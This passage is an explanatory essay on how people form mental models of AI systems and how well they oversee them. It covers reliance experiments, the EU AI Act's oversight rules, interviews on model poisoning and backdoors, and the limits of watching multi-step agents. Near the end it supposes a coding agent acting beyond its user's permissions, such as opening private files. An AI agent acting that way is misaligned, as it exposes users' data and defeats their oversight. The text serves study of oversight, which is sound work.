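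The same would happen to the agent if she were right about only 40% of unfamiliar flats. She would still know exactly where the program fails, but overriding it there would lower her score from 80% to 76.7%. Knowing the error boundary helps only someone who has a better option where the program fails, such as their own knowledge, a colleague or time to look up the answer.

### Trusting too little

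Researchers have paid less attention to under-reliance than to over-reliance, although *The Decision to Verify* (2026) points out that it can be just as harmful. Under-reliance is worse in the example with 300 flats, where the agent who trusts nothing gets 40 more flats wrong than the agent who knows the error boundary, compared with 25 more for the agent who trusts everything.

*The Decision to Verify* cites research in which some people hesitated to accept a model's predictions even when the model was much more accurate than people. Explanations didn't solve the problem. A wrong mental model could cause this if people generalise too far from a mistake, like the parents who lost confidence in a mostly useful chatbot after seeing strange errors. The wrong mental model could also last a long time, because an agent who has stopped opening the program for warehouses won't notice when an update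 fixes its predictions for them.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) measured under-reliance and over-reliance in teams that answered questions with help from AI systems. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. The two rates have different denominators, so they don't show that under-reliance was twice as common. Both rates were low, but they rose sharply when an AI agreed with a wrong answer.

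When a team had the wrong answer and one AI agreed, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time. When the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned their own correct answer more than 10% of the time. People seem to have treated agreement as evidence that an answer was right. This is reasonable if the AIs make different mistakes, but agreement is much weaker evidence if they tend to fail on the same questions.

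Teams that were better at the task weren't necessarily better at using the AIs. One strong team relied on them too little and one weak team relied on them too much, while teams in the middle came closest to relying on them the right amount. A strong team needs less advice, but it still has to recognise the few questions that the AI can answer better than it can.

### A writing assistant with deliberate mistakes

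In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that people who know more about how a system works catch fewer of its mistakes, though they had expected these people to catch more.

Researchers asked 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants to write a cover letter for a customer service job. Participants had 15 minutes, plus five more if needed. Whenever they pressed Tab, a language model offered up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers set it up so that two of every five suggestions contained a spelling or grammar mistake.

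Before writing, half of the participants watched a four-minute video about how to use the assistant, which was meant to give them a functional mental model. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how the assistant produced suggestions, which was meant to give them a structural model. The longer video explained, for example, that the assistant filters the language model's suggestions before showing them. In a quiz, 79% of the structural group knew this, compared with 21% of the functional group.

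| | Functional group | Structural group | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of suggestions accepted, per request | 65.1% | 68.5% | 0.253 |
| Share of accepted suggestions with a mistake | 14.6% | 22.6% | 0.084 |
| Accepted suggestions with a mistake, per 300 words | 1.8 | 3.3 | 0.015 |

Grammarly, a writing checker, also found more errors in the structural group's finished letters. The groups didn't differ significantly in how much they edited the suggestions, how much text they wrote themselves, or how the researchers rated their letters for relevance, clarity and tone.

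Rismani and colleagues suggest that the longer video made the assistant seem more competent, so people trusted it too much. The structural group did find the assistant easier to use, but the difference wasn't significant after correcting for the number of tests.

There are several reasons to doubt that the deeper mental model did any harm:

- In a pilot study with eight people, the result went the other way. Mistakes appeared in 22% of the suggestions that the functional group accepted and 11% of those that the structural group accepted.
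- English was the native language of 16 people in the functional group but only ten in the structural group. When the researchers took this into account, the differences in accepted mistakes were no longer significant (*p* = 0.132 for the share and 0.073 for the number per word). They don't report the same check for the Grammarly scores, which also count mistakes that people made themselves.
- The researchers didn't correct for multiple tests when they analysed the accepted mistakes, because this analysis was exploratory.

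The safest conclusion is that the longer video didn't help people catch mistakes. Similarly, in the apartment experiments, seeing a model's formula didn't help people correct a badly wrong price.

A structural mental model can be accurate and still include nothing about the error boundary. Neither video mentioned that many of the suggestions contained mistakes, which was what people most needed to know. Everyone noticed mistakes on their own, and both groups gave the suggestions low ratings for being error-free. Someone who picked suggestions at random would have accepted faulty ones about 40% of the time, so both groups were avoiding them to some extent.

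### Effort, time and incentives

People can also accept wrong answers without a wrong mental model. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have sensibly chosen to save effort by not checking every word. The participants may also have paid more attention to what a suggestion said than to its spelling.

Marvin's game can show how much difference effort makes. Suppose that a right answer earns *g*, a wrong one costs *l*, and working out the answer without the system is worth *v* after subtracting the effort. A person who wants the best result should accept when the chance that the system is right, *p*, satisfies

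*p* > (*l* + *v*) / (*g* + *l*)

In the game, *g* is 4, *l* is 16 and *v* is 0, so the threshold is 0.8. If pressing "compute" were tedious enough that a worker would pay 2 cents to avoid it, *v* would be −2 and the threshold would fall to 0.7. A worker who correctly believed that Marvin was right about 75% of red squares would then accept Marvin's answers about them. If a wrong answer cost only 4 cents and computing took no effort, the threshold would be 0.5. Time pressure also lowers the threshold, because it makes checking less worthwhile.

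In all these cases, the worker's mental model stays accurate but the worker accepts more wrong answers, so counting accepted mistakes can't show what caused them. Researchers can separate the causes by asking people how likely each answer is to be right before they decide what to do with it, as Steyvers and colleagues did. If people rate a wrong answer as likely to be right, their mental model is at fault. If they doubt it and accept it anyway, the cause is something else, such as effort, time pressure, incentives or the lack of a better answer.

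Researchers can also change the payoffs or the time limit while keeping the system and what people know about it the same. Any change in reliance then can't be due to a difference in what people learned about the system. Bansal and colleagues used the same payoffs throughout, which suited their question about learning, but we can't tell from their results how much of the workers' caution came from the 16-cent penalty.

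The right remedy for misplaced trust depends on its cause. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides methods for reducing over-reliance into those that get people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. Someone who already knows that the writing assistant makes mistakes won't gain much from another reminder, but might check more carefully if the assistant made them pause before accepting a suggestion.

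A simple test for the cover letters would be to show both groups the suggestions again and pay them for each mistake they find. If the structural group found as many as the functional group, its members could see the mistakes and had accepted them for some other reason. If they found fewer even when paid to look, differences in the groups' English would be a more likely explanation than the video.

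## Can the people who oversee a system be given a good enough mental model?

Practice and better design can give overseers a more useful mental model, but the experiments so far don't show that the improvement is large enough for most oversight jobs, or that it lasts. An overseer has to recognise, in time to act, that an output is wrong or that the system is handling a case it wasn't built for. She also needs the authority to act and a better option than accepting the output.

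How accurate an overseer's mental model must be depends partly on how rare the system's mistakes are. Suppose a loan officer reviews 1,000 decisions by the lender's model, 20 of which are wrong. If she doubts 80% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones, she doubts 16 wrong decisions and 98 right ones.

| Decisions by the model | Number | Number she doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 20 | 16 |
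| Right | 980 | 98 |

If she reverses every decision she doubts, she corrects 16 mistakes and makes 98 new ones, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 20 to 102. She reduces the number of mistakes only if

*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

where *e* is the share of the model's decisions that are wrong, *h* is the share of wrong decisions she reverses and *f* is the share of right decisions she reverses. With *e* at 2% and *h* at 80%, *f* has to be below about 1.6%. That is a very high standard for anyone who judges outputs only slightly better than chance, as people did with language models' answers in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

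The standard is lower if she can check a decision before reversing it. She would then have to check 114 decisions to correct 16 mistakes, or about seven for each mistake. The standard is also lower if missing a mistake does much more harm than reversing a correct decision. If a missed mistake does ten times as much harm, she does more good than harm even if she reverses every decision she doubts.

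### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include programs that judge whether people are creditworthy. The estate agent's pricing program probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but the lender's model would. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. The company that provides a high-risk system must supply it in a way that enables overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

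- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware that people may rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The first of these comes close to a functional mental model that includes the error boundary, but Article 14 sets no test of whether overseers have acquired one.

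Knowing about automation bias doesn't help overseers much by itself, because they still don't know which outputs to doubt. Similarly, the estate agent couldn't work out from her sales program's overall accuracy which flats it got wrong.

For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

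None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that came into force six days earlier, postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

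### Green's objection

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green argues from the evidence he reviews that people often can't perform the oversight these policies describe. He also argues that the policies do harm by making faulty algorithms look safe to use. Agencies and vendors can then avoid responsibility by blaming the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

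Green would make the institution responsible instead of the individual overseer. A government agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show empirical evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. If the same rule applied to the lender, it could count loan officers as a safeguard only after someone had tested them on decisions like the 1,000 above.

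Walter (2023), who wrote about the AI Act before the EU adopted it, agrees with Green and recommends using human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in that particular case. He cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants couldn't identify and improve an algorithm's wrong recommendations. Walter also complains that the Act doesn't consider human error in oversight. That criticism is too strong for the current text, which does mention automation bias, though it largely leaves companies to decide what to do about it.

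Green cites some of the better evidence against his own view. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied staff who screened calls to a child abuse hotline with the help of an algorithm's risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the scores that were wrong. They may have done this without an accurate mental model of the algorithm, because they had information from the calls that it didn't use. Participants in online experiments often have only the information on the screen.

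This is a good reason not to conclude from online experiments that oversight never works. But it also supports Green's proposal, because it suggests that we can only find out whether oversight works in a particular job by testing it there. Training alone may not be enough, since Green also notes that automation bias persists after training.

### Experts in machine learning

Knowing a lot about machine learning doesn't guarantee a clear idea of how a particular system can fail. Bieringer and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners at small European companies about how someone might attack the systems they were building. Nine of the 14 who filled in a questionnaire had PhDs. On an eight-question machine learning quiz, they averaged 6.6 correct answers, while guessing would have averaged 2.7.

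During the interviews, which lasted about 40 minutes, participants drew their systems on a digital whiteboard and talked about threats to them. The researchers then described three attacks and asked participants to add any relevant ones to their drawings:

- **Evasion:** the attacker changes an input slightly so that the model gets it wrong.
- **Poisoning:** the attacker tampers with the training data, for example so that a classifier labels any picture with a smiley as a cat.
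- **Membership inference:** the attacker works out from the model's outputs whether a certain record was in its training data.

Participants often confused these attacks with ordinary security problems. One said that an attacker would need to know which keys the company used to carry out evasion. Another thought that membership inference would require someone to log in to the company's computer. A third took a "backdoor" to be malicious code in a software library, but the researchers meant a pattern in the input that triggers an output of the attacker's choice. Passwords and encryption, which can keep out intruders, can't stop a customer from uploading a doctored picture in the normal way.

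Thirteen participants mentioned an ordinary security measure, and eight mentioned something that makes attacks on the model harder. Participants often did the second kind of thing for other reasons. For example, they retrained a model only to make it more accurate. About half doubted that anyone would have the motive or ability to attack their models. This doubt may have been reasonable for some, but one participant who worked in cybersecurity had seen criminals exploit gaps in AI systems for partly automated fraud.

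After the interviews, participants rated how well they had known various attacks beforehand. Most had at least heard of the common ones. Only one said he was familiar with any, and only with evasion attacks, but "familiar" meant being able to write down the mathematics.

Most practitioners' mental models also covered a whole workflow, whereas research on these attacks usually considers a single model. Six participants said that their workflow used machine learning in several places or that they had several workflows. This broader view is useful for oversight, because one model's mistake may become another model's input before any person sees it. But it seemed to make it harder for some participants to be specific. One listed the threats to his system as "internal threats, external threats".

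The interviews were about attacks, so they don't show how well these practitioners could predict their systems' ordinary mistakes. The sample was also small, and participants' education poorly predicted what they understood. One participant who reported no education in security correctly explained that someone could copy his company's model by sending it 100,000 images and collecting the results.

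### Practising on a speech translator

An overseer could learn about a system's failures by practising on examples before using it for real. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a similar approach with 45 crowd workers with varying levels of French. Each participant worked through 16 short passages and could listen to each sentence in French and read an English translation by Whisper, a widely used speech program.

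Each passage came with a multiple-choice question, which a language model answered using only the English text. Before the model answered, participants could send any of the sentences to a "professional translator", which replaced Whisper's version with a correct one. They had to work out which of Whisper's mistakes would lead to a wrong answer. General knowledge couldn't help them, because they didn't answer the questions themselves.

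For a passage of *n* sentences, a participant who sent *k* of them for retranslation scored

12 × (1 − *k*/*n*) points if the answer was right, and −6 points if it was wrong.

Suppose a passage has four sentences and the participant doubts only one. If *p* is the chance that this sentence will cause a wrong answer, leaving it alone earns 12(1 − *p*) − 6*p* = 12 − 18*p* points on average. Sending it earns 9 points, so she should send it if *p* is more than one in six.

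Whisper's mistakes led to a wrong answer for 11 of the 16 passages. Someone who accepted every translation would have got five answers right and scored −6, while someone who sent every sentence would have got all 16 right and scored 0. To score well, participants had to know where the mistakes were.

Participants' scores and accuracy generally improved as they went on. Those with intermediate French improved the fastest, and fluent speakers did well from the beginning. People with only basic French didn't learn to find the mistakes. They sent more and more sentences to avoid the penalty, and their scores got slightly worse.

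The researchers measured learning by how far each score fell short of the best possible one. Participants improved most on passages where the translation was incomplete or unnatural, or where the French was noisy or contained words that sound alike. Mistakes related to the topic were the hardest to learn. Whisper translated passages about sports worse than passages about science, but participants made little use of this difference, even though they knew the passages were about these two topics.

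Relying on awkward English to spot mistakes could also be risky. If a newer translator wrote smoothly but still got names or numbers wrong, people who looked for clumsy sentences would miss those mistakes.

It's unclear how much of the improvement came from a better mental model of Whisper. Participants may also have learned how the scoring worked, for example that sending one doubtful sentence is usually worth it. Testing them on a different translator with the same scoring could help tell these two effects apart.

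The differences between the language groups are also hard to interpret. The researchers sorted people partly by how well they rated other translations in the same session, so they moved some people who were good at judging translations into the fluent group. This may partly explain why the fluent group did better.

### Transcripts and highlighted mistakes

Han and colleagues also tested two aids, Whisper's transcript of the speech and highlighting of likely mistakes in the English text. Fifteen people used each aid, and 15 used neither. The table below shows the average final scores, with the share of questions answered correctly in the last column.

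| Aid | Basic French | Intermediate | Fluent | Everyone | Answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6 | 30.0 | 71.0 | 46.9 | 64.6% |
| Transcript | 34.0 | 56.7 | 54.2 | 49.8 | 68.0% |
| Highlighted mistakes | 41.8 | 34.1 | 43.0 | 38.5 | 70.0% |

Han and colleagues conclude that transcripts help people develop better mental models. Their evidence comes mostly from people with intermediate French, the only group in which they tested whether the difference between the aids was statistically significant. The other two groups scored lower with transcripts than without. The researchers suggest that fluent speakers listened less carefully when they could read the French. Each combination of aid and language group had only four to seven people, so some of these differences could easily be due to chance.

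The highlights led to the most right answers but the lowest scores. People tended to send any sentence with a highlight, including many that would have done no harm. They followed the highlights instead of learning which mistakes mattered. The highlighting tool also had access to a correct English version of each passage, which someone who needs a translation wouldn't have, so the highlights would probably be less accurate in real use.

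Unlike a highlight, which marks where one output may be wrong, a general description can cover cases the person hasn't seen yet. Participants had trouble discovering facts like "This program translates sports badly" on their own. Such a description would take a few seconds to read, though the reader would still have to notice when a passage was about sports. None of the groups received one, so the experiment can't show whether it would have helped. In the apartment experiments, a warning about unusual layouts helped people, but it appeared next to the apartment it applied to.

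### Do the gains from practice last?

Han and colleagues ran sessions of up to 40 minutes and didn't test participants again later. Bansal and colleagues' game with Marvin has the same limitation. Letting learners train a system as well as test it can teach them more, as it did for the children with the gesture recogniser, but it also takes more time.

Older research that Sanchez and colleagues cite gives some reason for optimism, because it found that understanding how a system worked improved people's learning, retention and transfer of skills. But a machine learning system's error boundary can move with every update, so an overseer who remembers her training perfectly may still be wrong about where the system errs.

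Practising on carefully chosen failures can also lead people to expect failures too often. In the translation game, 69% of the passages led to a wrong answer, which gave participants plenty of chances to learn. Someone who expected Whisper to fail that often in everyday use would waste a lot of time and money on retranslation. A training course could show people many failures but also tell them how common failures are in everyday use. It would then need to test whether they had learned both things.

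### Changing the task or the system

Another approach is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the system's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting advice, in an experiment with 199 participants. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing explanations alone. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and those who enjoy thinking hard benefited more than others.

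Answering first also takes time. If the loan officer needs ten minutes to reach her own decision, she would spend about 167 hours on 1,000 applications, and the model would save the lender very little work. She could do this for only a random sample, but then she would miss most of the mistakes in the rest.

This method may not improve her mental model of the system. It gives her an independent answer to compare with the output, which helps only if her judgement is good. The experiment doesn't show that people keep thinking for themselves once the system no longer requires it.

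Developers can also make the system easier to oversee. An update that stays correct wherever the old version was correct preserves what overseers have already learned, though this constraint sometimes makes the update less accurate than it could have been. Such an update can't fix a mental model that was already wrong, and the benefit lasts only as long as developers apply the same constraint to later updates.

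Building a system around concepts that people already have is a promising way to help them predict its ordinary behaviour. In Popowski and colleagues' experiment, people predicted the behaviour of such algorithms far better than that of the other algorithms after only a few minutes of study and practice. The benefit might last longer than that of a training course, because people have less to remember, but the experiment tested each person only once.

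Allowing a system to use only familiar concepts reduces accuracy little when it ranks posts by how well written they are, but may reduce it more when it predicts loan defaults. As with the network that sorts cats from dogs, an overseer who understands the concept a system uses may still not know which cases it gets wrong.

### Systems that act over many steps

These remedies all assume that a system produces an output and a person then decides what to do with it. An AI agent instead works toward a goal through a series of actions, such as reading files, running programs and filling in forms on websites. Sanchez and colleagues argue that agents may make it harder for people to form mental models, because these systems are opaque by design, adapt, and increasingly act on the user's behalf.

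Nobody could be expected to predict every action a system takes. If a programmer could predict each of a coding agent's actions with 95% accuracy, and her mistakes were independent, she would predict every action in a 50-step task only about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). This may not matter, because there are usually several acceptable ways to fix a bug. It is more important for her to know whether the agent might do something she wouldn't allow.

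She may not find this out by watching it work. Suppose each action has a 0.1% chance of going beyond what she would allow, independently of the others. If she watches the first 20 actions, she has a 98% chance of seeing nothing wrong. But over 500 actions, the chance that at least one goes beyond what she would allow is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. A mental model she formed by watching short tasks could therefore be badly wrong about long ones.

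A stop button helps the person overseeing an agent only if she can recognise a problem in time. If the agent takes 20 actions a minute and she needs 15 seconds to check each one, she needs five minutes to review one minute of its work. She could have it wait for her approval before every action, but then it would work no faster than she can check. If it waits only before actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting files or sending messages, she has less to check, but someone has to decide in advance which actions those are.

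Research on users' mental models of agents is at an early stage. Sanchez and colleagues cite Brachman and colleagues (2025) on what users know and want to know about an agentic chatbot, and Petridis and colleagues (2026) on how people communicate long tasks to humans and to AI. Sanchez and colleagues still ask which research methods suit these systems, and how to study a mental model that keeps changing as people use one. At their workshop, they plan to pair researchers to draw out each other's mental models of a coding agent or an image generator. This could help them compare methods, but it isn't designed to measure how well people predict what an agent will do.

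Prediction tests could still be useful if they covered an agent's limits instead of its next step. For example, researchers could describe a task and ask a programmer whether the agent would open a certain private file if the file seemed relevant. They could then run the task many times and count how often the agent opened the file. A programmer who wrongly believed that listing the file in .gitignore kept the agent from opening it would fail this test before exposing any real data.

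Blocking the agent's access to the private files would be safer still, because a wrong belief about .gitignore then couldn't expose them. The programmer wouldn't need to predict what the agent would do with those files, but whoever set the permissions would need an accurate mental model of what those permissions blocked.
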